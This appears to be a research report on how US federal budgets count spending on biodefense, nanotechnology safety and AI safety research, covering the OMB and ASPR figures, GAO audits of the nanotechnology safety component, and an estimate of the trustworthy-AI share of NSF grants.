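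Estimates also depend on how they treat military spending. For fiscal 2007, Sell and Watson counted $555 million for the Defense Department, while a later edition of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count listed $1,447 million. Much of the difference is probably protection for troops, which Sell and Watson left out. Homeland Security could not give Sell and Watson all its figures, and several agencies had merged biodefense programs into larger budget lines, which made biodefense spending look higher than it was.

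After 2013 the series widened to cover health security, and later articles appeared in the journal *Health Security*. *Federal Funding for Health Security in FY2016* (Boddie, Sell and Watson, 2015) sorts the funding into five groups of programs: biodefense, radiological and nuclear, chemical, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and multiple-hazard preparedness. The total was an estimated $14.24 billion in fiscal 2018, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). The president requested $13.6 billion for fiscal 2019, 56 percent of it for multiple-hazard programs.

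The wider definition accounts for almost all of the apparent doubling in spending between 2014 and 2018 when the two series are joined. Counted consistently, health security funding had fallen by roughly $1 billion since 2010, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs*.

The totals in both series also combine research with purchases, grants to states and hospital planning. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) lists research, development, procurement and stockpiling of drugs and vaccines as a single area of federal support. This grouping makes sense for describing policy, since the same product moves through all these stages, but it gives no separate research figure to compare with the one for climate science.

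### The analysis that Congress required

Until 2023, the government did not publish its own total for biodefense spending. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) listed 24 departments, agencies and other bodies with biodefense activities. Each negotiated its budget separately with OMB, and congressional subcommittees decided on the programs in their own areas without looking at biodefense as a whole. The commission, a private panel led by former officials of both parties, argued that budgets often depended more on past funding levels than on the threat. Its examples were environmental detection, which received millions of dollars a year despite doubts about its value, and hospital preparedness, which received pennies per person.

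The commission wanted OMB to send Congress a yearly crosscut of spending across agencies and a five-year plan. It also pointed out that much of the money came from emergency appropriations: $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. Congress took seven months to approve the Zika money, and in the meantime the government took funds from existing biodefense programs. A count of regular appropriations misses these emergency sums, which in some years are comparable to all other funding.

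GAO had similar concerns about coordination. In *Biodefense* (2019), it told Congress that no single agency could solve some problems, such as assessing threats across the whole government. The White House had issued a biodefense strategy in 2018, along with an order for agencies to collect and assess data on their biodefense activities. GAO reviewed the strategy in *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) and called for further work to make it effective. GAO and the commission were arguing for a government-wide analysis before OMB produced one, so their criticisms do not apply to OMB's analysis.

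The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to submit that analysis every year alongside the president's budget request, starting with fiscal 2023. The first, OMB's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), is dated about ten months after the request it analyzes.

| Department or agency ($ millions) | 2022, enacted | 2023, requested |
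|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 8,237 | 6,689 |
| Defense | 1,315 | 1,720 |
| Agency for International Development | 1,156 | 1,217 |
| Agriculture | 527 | 593 |
| Homeland Security | 429 | 355 |
| Eleven others | 391 | 699 |
| Total | 12,055 | 11,273 |

These figures exclude classified programs, the emergency money for COVID-19, and a separate request for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, which is nearly eight times the regular total. OMB attributed much of the drop in health spending to 2022 COVID-19 services that it did not expect to repeat.

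OMB asked agencies to identify every program that advanced the national strategy, or could be expected to. Where only part of a program concerned biodefense, the agency estimated a percentage. If the work served several purposes, such as prevention and detection, OMB divided the money equally among them, regardless of how the program actually spent it. The National Science Foundation does not appear in the results, although Sell and Watson had credited it with $15 million a year.

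The breakdown by purpose is the weakest part of the analysis. OMB could not assign $2.9 billion of the 2023 request, about a quarter, to any purpose. According to its summary, about 90 percent of the money supports preparedness, response or detection, but this is true only if the unassigned money is excluded. Including it lowers the share to 68 percent. The summary also lists prevention at 6 percent, but the table shows $264 million, or 2.3 percent of the total.

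The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) conceded that its categories were dated, overlapped, and did not match the way agencies plan their budgets. It intended to use new definitions in later reports. These may be better, but they would make the first year's figures hard to compare with later ones, as happened repeatedly with OMB's climate counts.

The analysis names departments but doesn't list their programs, so an outsider can't check which programs an agency included. In December 2023 the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), a research institute in Washington, published an alternative, the *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), which presents the budget as an interactive visualization. *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (Regan, 2023) explains that it is meant to make total federal investment in biodefense more transparent. It covers biological risks from all sources, so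 it follows the broad approach.

### Research and stockpiles

The most detailed recent figures cover medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs and tests a country would need in a health emergency. They come from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) gives a total of $6.7 billion for fiscal 2025 and lists the spending line by line, so readers can separate most of the research from the purchases.

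| Fiscal 2025, enacted | $ millions | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 2,852 | Basic, early and clinical research |
| BARDA, advanced research and development | 1,015 | Late-stage development of products |
| BARDA, Project BioShield | 825 | Late-stage development and first purchases |
| BARDA, pandemic influenza | 308 | Development, factories and some stockpiling |
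| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | Purchases, storage and replacement |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 440 | Laboratory work, surveillance and guidance |
| Food and Drug Administration | 261 | Review of products and regulatory science |
| Total | 6,681 | |

BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, is the part of ASPR that pays companies to take promising products through late trials and approval. Its advanced research account and the NIH figure add up to $3.9 billion, or 58 percent of the total. This sum only approximates research spending because it includes BARDA's management costs and leaves out $164 million for developing influenza tests, vaccines and treatments, as well as the development work within BioShield, which ASPR does not separate from purchases.

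The $3.9 billion also covers chemical and radiological threats and treatments for burns and blast injuries. Excluding the budget lines labeled for these purposes leaves about $3.6 billion. Roughly $930 million of that is for antimicrobials, mainly against drug-resistant infections. Resistance is a serious public health problem and can make an attack harder to treat, but hospitals would need these drugs even without the threat of biological weapons.

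The total is much smaller if it includes only the diseases that ASPR lists mainly because of deliberate threats: anthrax, botulism, smallpox, and Ebola and its relatives. In fiscal 2025, NIH had about $44 million for these diseases and BARDA's advanced research account had about $126 million, which together is less than a twentieth of the $3.6 billion. This $170 million understates spending on defense against attack, because ASPR groups plague and some other agents under a general heading, and because research on vaccines that can be adapted to many diseases may be the best protection against an engineered one. NIH and BARDA's research account had about $680 million for work that applies to many threats.

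Stockpile spending follows older priorities. In 2025, the stockpile had $164 million for anthrax drugs and vaccines, more than for any other disease, and $118 million for smallpox. Another $352 million went to sustaining the supplies. These purchases protect people but produce no new knowledge, and counting them as research would add almost $1 billion to the biological total.

The NIH figure is the largest in the table and one of the least certain. NIH doesn't budget for biodefense as a single program. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* explains that the agency has used software since 2008 to match the text of funded projects to lists of terms chosen by its scientists. This method is more consistent than letting each office decide what to report, but a project can match the biodefense terms while dealing mostly with ordinary infections.

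NIH based its 2025 figure on actual 2024 spending in the biodefense category. NIAID has since dropped biodefense and pandemic preparedness as a separate research area and reorganized its work around infectious disease and immunology. ASPR therefore warns that the NIH numbers are an overestimate, but does not say by how much. NIH also changed its counting method in fiscal 2025 to reduce double counting, so some categories show decreases that are not real cuts (NIH 2026).

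The $440 million figure for CDC depends heavily on what ASPR counts as a countermeasure. Sell and Watson's total for the 2014 request included $658 million for CDC's support to state and local preparedness. ASPR's table lists only $1 million for the office that manages those grants, so it seems to exclude the grants. Leaving them out is probably the right choice for measuring research spending.

ASPR's total also excludes military research. The most recent official figure for the whole Defense Department is the $1.7 billion that OMB reported in the department's request for 2023, which covers more than research. More recent figures are available for individual budget lines in the Chemical and Biological Defense Program. The advanced development line grew from $140.6 million in 2014 to $232.6 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, a compilation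 of federal budget data. The basic research line shrank from $50.7 million to $37.8 million over the same period, according to a companion HigherGov page. Both lines include chemical as well as biological defense, and the program has other lines, so adding the two gives neither the program's total nor its spending on biological research.

### Funding changes in 2025 and 2026

For fiscal 2026 the president asked Congress to cut ASPR's budget from $3.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Congress raised it to $3.7 billion instead. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) again proposes cuts for fiscal 2027, mostly to research and hospital preparedness.

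| ASPR programs ($ millions) | 2025, final | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, advanced research and development | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile, without salaries | 918 | 938 | 938 |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense", without salaries | 2 | 2 | 327 |

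BARDA's research account would lose 28 percent, while the stockpile would keep its funding. The items eliminated would include $10 million for "Disease X", the usual name for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The sum is small, but it is one of the few budget lines specifically for unfamiliar diseases, and an engineered disease might well be unfamiliar.

Program names can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. Funding for "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow by $325 million to operate and maintain a national reserve of pharmaceutical ingredients. The reserve could help in a pandemic, but it is a supply program for essential medicines, not a research program.

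ASPR's countermeasure budget overstates the 2026 request. It shows $6.7 billion for that year, the same as in 2025, but about $1.7 billion of this is for pandemic preparedness research at NIH, which the appendix describes as a professional judgment, meaning the agency's estimate of what it needs. Without that item, the NIH figure falls from $2.9 billion in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, and the overall total falls to about $5.0 billion.

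A reduction of that size is consistent with the administration's other proposals. NIAID planned to cut its research project grants by $1.79 billion, or 43.5 percent, in 2026. The plan covered all the institute's subjects, including HIV, and part of the saving would have come from a cap on universities' overhead costs. Congress instead gave NIH as a whole $458 million more than in 2025, according to CRS. Biodefense research may not have kept its share, however, given the change in NIAID's priorities.

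ASPR also estimated that the country would need $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that $53.5 billion of this is for 2027 to 2029, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. BARDA's part rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The agencies made these estimates without considering competing priorities, so the figures reflect ambition more than likely spending.

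ASPR (2026) publicly announced that about 65 percent of the need was for technologies that work against several threats. In the budget itself, the 65 percent also includes emerging infectious diseases such as influenza, and the multi-threat work alone is 34 percent.

Appropriations don't fully measure preparedness, because an agency can lose staff and expertise in a year when its funding hardly changes. The administration cut CDC's workforce by a quarter in 2025, according to *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025). In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, Friedrichs presents a Center for Strategic and International Studies working group's advice that the government reverse the decline of its biodefense programs. The group also proposed a White House office with authority to integrate biodefense budgets, according to the text reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2026). The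 Bipartisan Commission had asked for much the same thing eight years earlier.

### Laboratory safety and oversight of risky research

There is no reliable estimate of federal spending on biosafety research, the study of how laboratory accidents happen and which precautions work. Neither OMB nor ASPR has a category for it. It would fit best in the $264 million that OMB's analysis lists for prevention, but that category covers much else, and some biosafety work may be in the $2.9 billion that OMB did not assign to any purpose.

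The closest item in Sell and Watson's tables is a Pentagon program called "Biosecurity, Biosafety, Threat Agent Detection and Response", which had $172 million in 2009. The Pentagon later merged it into a wider program of cooperation with foreign countries. The tables don't show how much of the money went to safety research rather than to equipment and training.

Spending on routine safety work is also hard to find. Universities and government laboratories pay for safety officers, protective equipment and ventilation as part of their running costs, and the federal government often covers its share through the overhead on research grants. Analysts have searched grant records for climate research and could do the same for studies of laboratory accidents, but this would miss work inside government laboratories.

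Oversight of risky research costs little compared with the research, because it consists mostly of people reviewing proposals. The rules can change considerably without any change in the budget. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. Gain-of-function research gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. The order also required agencies to suspend such dangerous research in the United States until a new policy replaced the 2024 oversight rules. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy.

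An executive order can't appropriate money, so this one did not add to biosecurity spending, and it could lower the reported total. NIH's biodefense category combines protective research with experiments that may increase the risk of a pandemic, so suspending one of those experiments reduces the agency's reported biodefense spending. A drop in that figure could therefore reflect weaker pandemic defenses or a lower risk of research causing a pandemic.

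## Nanotechnology safety research in the United States budget

Biosafety research has no separate budget category, but agencies have reported a figure for nanotechnology safety research since fiscal 2005. Auditors and outside analysts have disputed the amount. The figure is even less reliable as a measure of spending on catastrophic risk, because the money pays for studies of toxic materials, not of the self-replicating machines that worried Posner.

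Nanotechnology is the understanding and control of matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometers, or billionths of a meter. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. Some materials behave differently at this scale. For example, copper becomes transparent, and gold, which is normally inert, speeds up chemical reactions. Companies already use nanoscale materials in products such as sunscreen, stain-resistant clothing and computer chips.

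The National Nanotechnology Initiative began in fiscal 2001 to coordinate federal research, and 20 departments, agencies and commissions now take part. According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), the initiative has no research money of its own and can't tell agencies what to fund. Each agency works out how much of its research counts as nanotechnology and reports the amount to OMB, so the combined figures are a crosscut, like the one for climate science. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, publishes them in a yearly supplement to the president's budget.

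A 2003 act requires the supplement to divide the spending into categories called program component areas. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions* lists five: foundational research; applications, devices and systems; research infrastructure; education and workforce development; and responsible development, which includes safety. The first two received $1.92 billion of the $2.25 billion total in fiscal 2024, or 85 percent, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), so the initiative funds mostly capability research.

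### The safety component since 2006

| Fiscal year | Component | Component ($ millions) | Whole initiative ($ millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Environment, health and safety | 37.7 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| 2010 | Environment, health and safety | 90.2 | about 1,900 | 5% |
| 2023, actual | Responsible development | 52.9 | 2,161.7 | 2.4% |
| 2024, actual | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
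| 2025, estimated | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026, requested | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

The older component covered only environmental, health and safety research. The newer one, responsible development, also covers social, ethical and legal questions and the integrity and reproducibility of research. Despite this broader scope, its 2024 figure is 40 percent below the 2010 safety figure, even before adjusting for inflation. Spending on safety alone has probably fallen further, unless agencies have moved some safety projects to other components.

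President Trump requested $1.45 billion for the whole initiative in fiscal 2026, 35 percent less than the $2.2 billion that President Biden had requested for 2025. The request for responsible development fell 71 percent, from $53.1 million to $15.5 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would take the largest cuts, $11.9 million each, with NIH falling from $20.1 million to $8.2 million and NSF from $15.1 million to $3.2 million. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers and spends all its nanotechnology money on safety, would go from $9.6 million to nothing. The Pentagon's nanotechnology research budget would grow to $394 million, none of it for responsible development.

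The 2026 figure is a poor forecast of what agencies will spend. The White House sent the request to Congress in May 2025 but did not publish the supplement until April 2026, when the fiscal year was half over. By then Congress had rejected the proposed cut to NSF's overall budget but left NSF to decide how much to spend on nanotechnology safety.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's actual spending often exceeds its request. For 2023, the initiative requested nearly $2.0 billion and reported spending nearly $2.2 billion. Its supplement for fiscal 2025 explains that most of the money comes from general research programs, which makes it hard to predict how many nanotechnology proposals will win grants.

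According to the same supplement, deciding what counts as nanotechnology can be hard because the field is now part of so much other research. An agency's choice of what to include can greatly change its reported spending. NASA's estimated nanotechnology spending for 2024 was $11.5 million in one supplement, but the actual figure in the next was $80.1 million, after NASA began to include previously unreported work by its science directorate.

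The crosscut also overlaps with those for other risks. BARDA, the agency that helps companies develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies, reported nanotechnology investments related to the COVID-19 pandemic of $2.9 billion in 2020 and $1.7 billion in 2021. The 2020 sum is larger than the whole initiative's regular budget in any recent year, and the National Science and Technology Council leaves both sums off its funding graph. The Pentagon's figure includes work by its chemical and biological defense office, and several agencies fund nanoscale hardware for AI.

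### The projects behind the figure

In its 2008 audit, GAO examined the $37.7 million that the initiative reported for safety research in fiscal 2006. It obtained records of 119 projects from five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of the money. The auditors judged each project's main purpose from documents such as abstracts and grant applications and discussed doubtful cases with agency officials.

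They concluded that 22 of the projects, with 18 percent of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these used nanotechnology to address other hazards. For example, NSF had funded better water filters and ways to clean polluted soil, and NIOSH had counted work on sensors for toxic gases.

GAO attributed the problem largely to a change of categories. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The categories introduced in 2005 did not include one, so program managers put projects already under way into the closest category, safety. Agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a project among several categories. NSF split the budgets of some of its large research centers, while the other four agencies assigned every project to a single category.

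The safety figure also left out relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration had no research budget, but from 2004 to 2007 it used operating funds for 15 projects on nanomaterials, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. While developing nanoscale methods of delivering drugs, NIH learned how toxic the materials were and whether they built up in the body, but it reported this research under another component because the main purpose was treatment. GAO did not total the missing work, so its audit shows that the figure included the wrong projects but not whether it was too high overall.

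John Marburger, the director of the White House science office, replied for the initiative. He generally accepted the findings but wrote that the count was "open to reasonable, different interpretations". He said agencies already had extensive guidance and small differences in reporting did not harm the coordination of research. GAO had itself found the coordination effective, so this was a reasonable defense of how the initiative managed its research, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the figure to compare budgets. Marburger offered to discuss the matter with the agencies, but the office issued no new guidance, and GAO eventually closed its recommendation as not implemented.

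Four years later GAO repeated the exercise with fiscal 2010 projects, in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), and found much the same problem.

| | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies examined | 5 | 7 |
| Projects reported as safety research | 119 | 236 |
| Money reported for them | $37.0 million | $91.4 million |
| Projects not clearly or mainly about safety | 22 | 43 |
| Money for those projects | $6.5 million | $15.5 million |
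| NSF's part of that money | $6.4 million | $10.0 million |

NSF officials told the auditors that they reported any project with some relevance to safety, although the official definition called for research "primarily directed" at safety. Some of the other doubtful projects were hard to classify under any rule. For instance, a single experiment may test both whether a new drug made with nanoparticles works and whether it is safe.

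Despite these errors, the growth between the two years seems real. The doubtful share of the money was almost the same in both years, at 18 and 17 percent, and the amount that GAO accepted roughly doubled even without the two agencies it had added. Reported spending on climate technology had also grown quickly, but GAO could not tell whether that growth came from new money or new definitions.

The second audit also recommended that the White House science office develop performance measures for safety research and estimate the cost of the necessary work. In 2016, an official of the initiative told GAO that neither existed beyond what was in earlier plans and budgets, and GAO also closed these recommendations as not implemented.

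### An independent inventory

A Washington research institute and a charity set up the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in 2005, and the project compiled its own inventory of safety research. It first counted about $27 million, compared with an official estimate of $39 million a year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research* (2005). A stricter count of "highly relevant" research found $11 million for 2005, or 1 percent of the initiative's budget, according to a later Pew report.

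The dispute sharpened in February 2008, when the National Nanotechnology Initiative published a strategy for safety research. It listed 246 projects that cost $68 million in fiscal 2006, far more than the $37.7 million in the initiative's own budget figures for that year. Maynard (2008), chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told a House committee in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* that only 62 of the projects were highly relevant to the risks, and that these had received about $13 million. He said the rest had some relevance but generally focused more on applications.

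The project's analysts read the published abstracts and graded each study as highly relevant, substantially relevant, somewhat relevant, or marginal. They also graded the studies in their own, larger inventory, which included relevant studies missing from the government's list. Together with the official figures and GAO's audit, these grades produced seven different funding amounts for a single year.

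| Count for fiscal 2006 | Research included | $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| The initiative's safety strategy | Projects with any relevance to safety | 68 |
| The initiative's budget figures | Projects mainly about safety, as judged by agencies | 37.7 |
| GAO's audit of five agencies | Projects mainly about safety, as judged by auditors | 30.5 |
| Maynard, full inventory | Highly or substantially relevant projects | 37.8 |
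| Maynard, full inventory | Highly relevant projects only | 20.4 |
| Maynard, the strategy's list | Highly or substantially relevant projects | 28.9 |
| Maynard, the strategy's list | Highly relevant projects only | 12.8 |

The highest amount is more than five times the lowest, but much of the gap comes from differing definitions. The $68 million figure is based on a broad definition and the $37.7 million figure on a narrow one. Maynard agreed that the initiative was right to list all 246 projects but objected that it had not graded them or given the cost of each.

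Maynard's testimony gave most prominence to the lowest amount, but the $20.4 million from the full inventory is a better estimate of spending on highly relevant research because it includes studies that the government funded but did not list. The gap between that estimate and $12.8 million shows a separate failing, the government's poor knowledge of its own research.

The inventory also has weaknesses. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Estimated annual funding* divides a study's total budget by its length in years, which may not match what the agency spent in any one year. The totals may be too low because some studies lacked funding information and some agencies had not released figures for work in their own laboratories. The grades also depended on judgment. In February 2008 the project put the highly relevant share of the government's list at 40 percent, according to *Federal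 nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008), but by April its estimate had fallen to 25 percent.

Maynard wanted Congress to reserve at least 10 percent of the initiative's budget for safety research, including $50 million a year for specific questions that regulators and companies needed answered soon. By that standard, the government should have spent about $225 million in fiscal 2024, more than four times what it reported spending on all responsible development.

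Maynard also asked for public data on every project. The yearly supplement gives amounts by agency and component but describes only selected examples of the research, so readers still can't use it to repeat GAO's audit or the inventory.

### Self-replicating machines

Both sides in this dispute were counting research on toxicity and exposure. GAO matched each of the 97 projects it accepted for 2006 to one of the initiative's research priorities: 43 to human health, 25 to the environment, 13 to risk management, 11 to measurement methods, and 5 to exposure. In 2010, researchers most often studied carbon nanotubes, nanoscale silver, and nanoscale titanium dioxide. Agencies updated the safety strategy in 2024, and the program now also covers micro- and nanoplastics, the tiny fragments shed by plastic products as they break down.

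A toxic material in wide use might injure people across a whole country for decades before anyone noticed, as asbestos did. That would be a national catastrophe, but it would develop slowly, and governments could ban the material once they understood the danger.

Posner's *Catastrophe* discussed a much faster disaster, in which tiny machines make copies of themselves from whatever material is around them and nobody can stop them. The engineer Eric Drexler had described the possibility in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and it became known as "gray goo". The argument rests on repeated doubling. Suppose each machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself once an hour. Starting from one machine, there are 2ⁿ machines after *n* hours. After 100 hours there are about 10³⁰, with a total weight of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth.

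The calculation assumes that the machines never run short of energy or raw materials. Many bacteria can double in number in less than an hour, but they soon use up their food. A machine would have to use a much wider range of materials than any bacterium does, and no one has built anything close to such a machine.

In 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), they wrote that they had heard no evidence that self-replicating mechanical nanomachines would be developed in the foreseeable future. Their safety recommendations dealt mainly with loose nanoparticles, which factories were already making.

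The United States Congress raised the subject in the same 2003 act that set up the yearly supplement. It asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to consider whether the country needed standards or strategies for several possible developments, including self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into the environment. The council's review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), was less dismissive than the British one. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of systems that build products molecule by molecule, and it favored funding experiments to test the theory. Dangerous systems can't be ruled out while their performance remains so hard to predict.

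By then, Drexler had become less worried about accidents. In a 2004 article, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanoscale manufacturing would not need machines that could copy themselves independently, and that a fixed factory would be safer and more efficient. If they are right, ordinary industry is unlikely to produce a runaway machine by accident. Someone could still try to build one on purpose, although it would probably be harder to make than a biological weapon.

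The two reviews are the closest thing to government-funded research on protecting against self-replicating machines. In both, a committee assessed the subject as one topic among many. No government is known to have funded a research program on how to prevent or contain such machines. None of the initiative's safety priorities in GAO's audit mentions them, although the definition of the safety component is broad enough to include such research.

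The component's name is accurate, because toxicity is a safety problem, but a reader who takes "nanotechnology safety" to mean protection from the self-replicating machines in Posner's book would overstate spending on that protection by the entire amount. GAO's auditors found a different kind of error, and their corrections reduced the safety figure for 2006 by less than a fifth. If every dollar in the component had gone to excellent research on toxicity, the figure would have passed the audit, even though none of the money would have gone to protection against self-replicating machines.

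Spending almost nothing on the scenario may be reasonable. Researchers can test the toxicity of a carbon nanotube today, but they have no self-replicating machine to study, and early work on defenses might be useless against whatever design eventually proved possible. The argument for spending something is that a small group could monitor the field for signs that such machines were becoming feasible, using a tiny share of a $2 billion budget. A comparison limited to global catastrophes should therefore include close to zero for nanotechnology. One that also includes slow, national-scale harm from toxic materials could use $53.9 million as a rough upper figure for what agencies reported for 2024.

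## AI safety research in the United States budget

The government publishes detailed totals for AI research and development (R&D), but unlike for nanotechnology, it has no official figure for safety research. The evidence on AI safety spending comes from a sample of university grants, a few small programs, and the budget of a testing center in the Commerce Department.

### The federal total

The government began reporting a combined figure for AI R&D with the fiscal 2020 budget request, after an executive order called for a standard method. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, collects the amounts from agencies, so the total is a crosscut like those for climate science and nanotechnology. NITRD divides the total into "core AI", which is research mainly about AI, such as machine learning and computer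 vision, and AI work within other fields of computing, such as robotics and large-scale data analysis.

The latest figures, from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (May 2026), total about $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025, including $2.4 billion for core AI.

| AI R&D, both parts ($ millions) | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
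|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Pentagon | 805.6 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| Energy Department | 467.5 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| All others | 543.2 | 536.1 | 390.9 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

AI received about 2 percent of federal R&D funding in 2024. The 2026 request is a third below the 2025 estimate, but Congress had already rejected the proposed cuts to NSF and NIH when the supplement came out.

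NIH has the largest total and supplies more than half of the AI money outside the core category. However, it seems to calculate its figures by applying fixed percentages to its other computing budgets instead of counting projects. In each of the three years, it counted 40.3 percent of its large-scale data research and 24.3 percent of its spending on powerful computers as AI. A cut to its general computing budget would therefore lower the reported AI total even if no AI project lost funding.

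NITRD had earlier reported a 2024 total of about $3.0 billion, based on enacted budgets. The later actual figure is 30 percent higher. Agencies may have funded more AI proposals than they expected, or they may have counted more of their existing work as AI. The tables also omit some research. They give no figures for the National Security Agency or the intelligence agencies' research office, although both take part in NITRD.

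NSF publishes its own count of its AI funding, which rises 3 percent, from $635.7 million in 2024 to $655.2 million in the 2026 request. The supplement's figures for the same agency and years fall by 37 percent. Taking the 2024 figure from one document and the 2026 figure from the other would show a cut of about 20 percent.

Contract data give much larger sums. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) identified 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value.

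The potential value is what the government would pay if it used the contracts in full, and most of it is in contracts that agencies will price order by order. The $7.2 billion is more certain, but it covers about two and a half years. That is roughly $2.8 billion a year, which matches the 2026 request for AI R&D, but the two figures measure different things. Contracts include finished software and services that are not research, and they exclude grants, which NSF and NIH use to fund most university research. The search also counts the full value of any contract that mentions AI, however briefly. The NITRD total is the better measure for comparing research budgets, despite its faults.

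Neither method separates safety from other AI research. The White House supplement lists focus areas for core AI without giving amounts for each, and the amounts would not help much to isolate safety spending, because safety work is spread across the areas. The supplement groups work on robustness (reliability in unfamiliar conditions) with work on new abilities such as planning and reasoning. It puts interpretability research, which studies how a system reaches its outputs, under security, along with research on keeping AI systems controllable and countering AI-driven cyberattacks. It includes reducing the risks of AI in an item about raising productivity through cooperation between people and machines.

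Much of the newest money is for using AI. In July 2026, the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in scientific research, although overall research funding was set to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The House Science Committee also lists $150 million that Congress gave the Energy Department in 2025 to prepare scientific data for AI systems, and $115 million to speed up national security work with AI.

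### A sample of university grants

To estimate the share of funding that went to safety, the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined grants made in fiscal 2018 to 2022 by NSF's computer science directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. It measured funding for "trustworthy AI", a government term for systems that are safe, reliable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. NSF had not published a figure for this research.

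The analysts searched NSF's online award database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "AI". They kept the search broad to catch nearly every AI grant, and it returned about 1,000 grants a year, many not really about AI. They then drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and gave each grant a main research direction and, in some cases, a second or third. They set aside grants that did not concern AI.

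| Research direction | Example of a project | Share of the directorate's AI funding |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Training data that stops a vision system from relying on misleading patterns | About 6% |
| Interpretability | Finding which parts of a resume affect an algorithm's score | About 2% |
| Fairness | Removing racial or gender bias from a model | About 2% |
| Privacy | Teaching a model without using private data | From under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022 |

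Together these directions received about 10 to 15 percent of AI funding in a typical year. Including grants with only a partial focus on trustworthy AI raises the five-year figure to about 18 percent. The rest went to making AI more capable, including shared resources such as university computing clusters, and to applying existing AI methods in other sciences.

The samples were small, so the shares are imprecise. When a share *p* of the grants in a random sample of *n* has some property, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 12 percent and 100 grants, this is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or 6.4 percentage points either way, so the true share for that year could be anywhere from about 6 to 18 percent.

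The actual margins are wider because the analysts discarded grants that did not concern AI before calculating the shares. The table shows the effect if, for example, 60 of every 100 sampled grants concerned AI.

| Sample | Grants used | Margin for a share of 12 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One year, all sampled grants | 100 | ± 6.4 points |
| Five years, all sampled grants | 500 | ± 2.8 points |
| One year, AI grants only | 60 | ± 8.2 points |
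| Five years, AI grants only | 300 | ± 3.7 points |

The formula also treats every grant as equal, but the study's percentages are shares of money, so one large grant can change a percentage a lot. If the standard deviation of grant sizes equals their average, the margins grow by about 40 percent, and the five-year margin for AI grants becomes 5.2 percentage points. Sampling a tenth of all the grants narrows the margins by about 5 percent.

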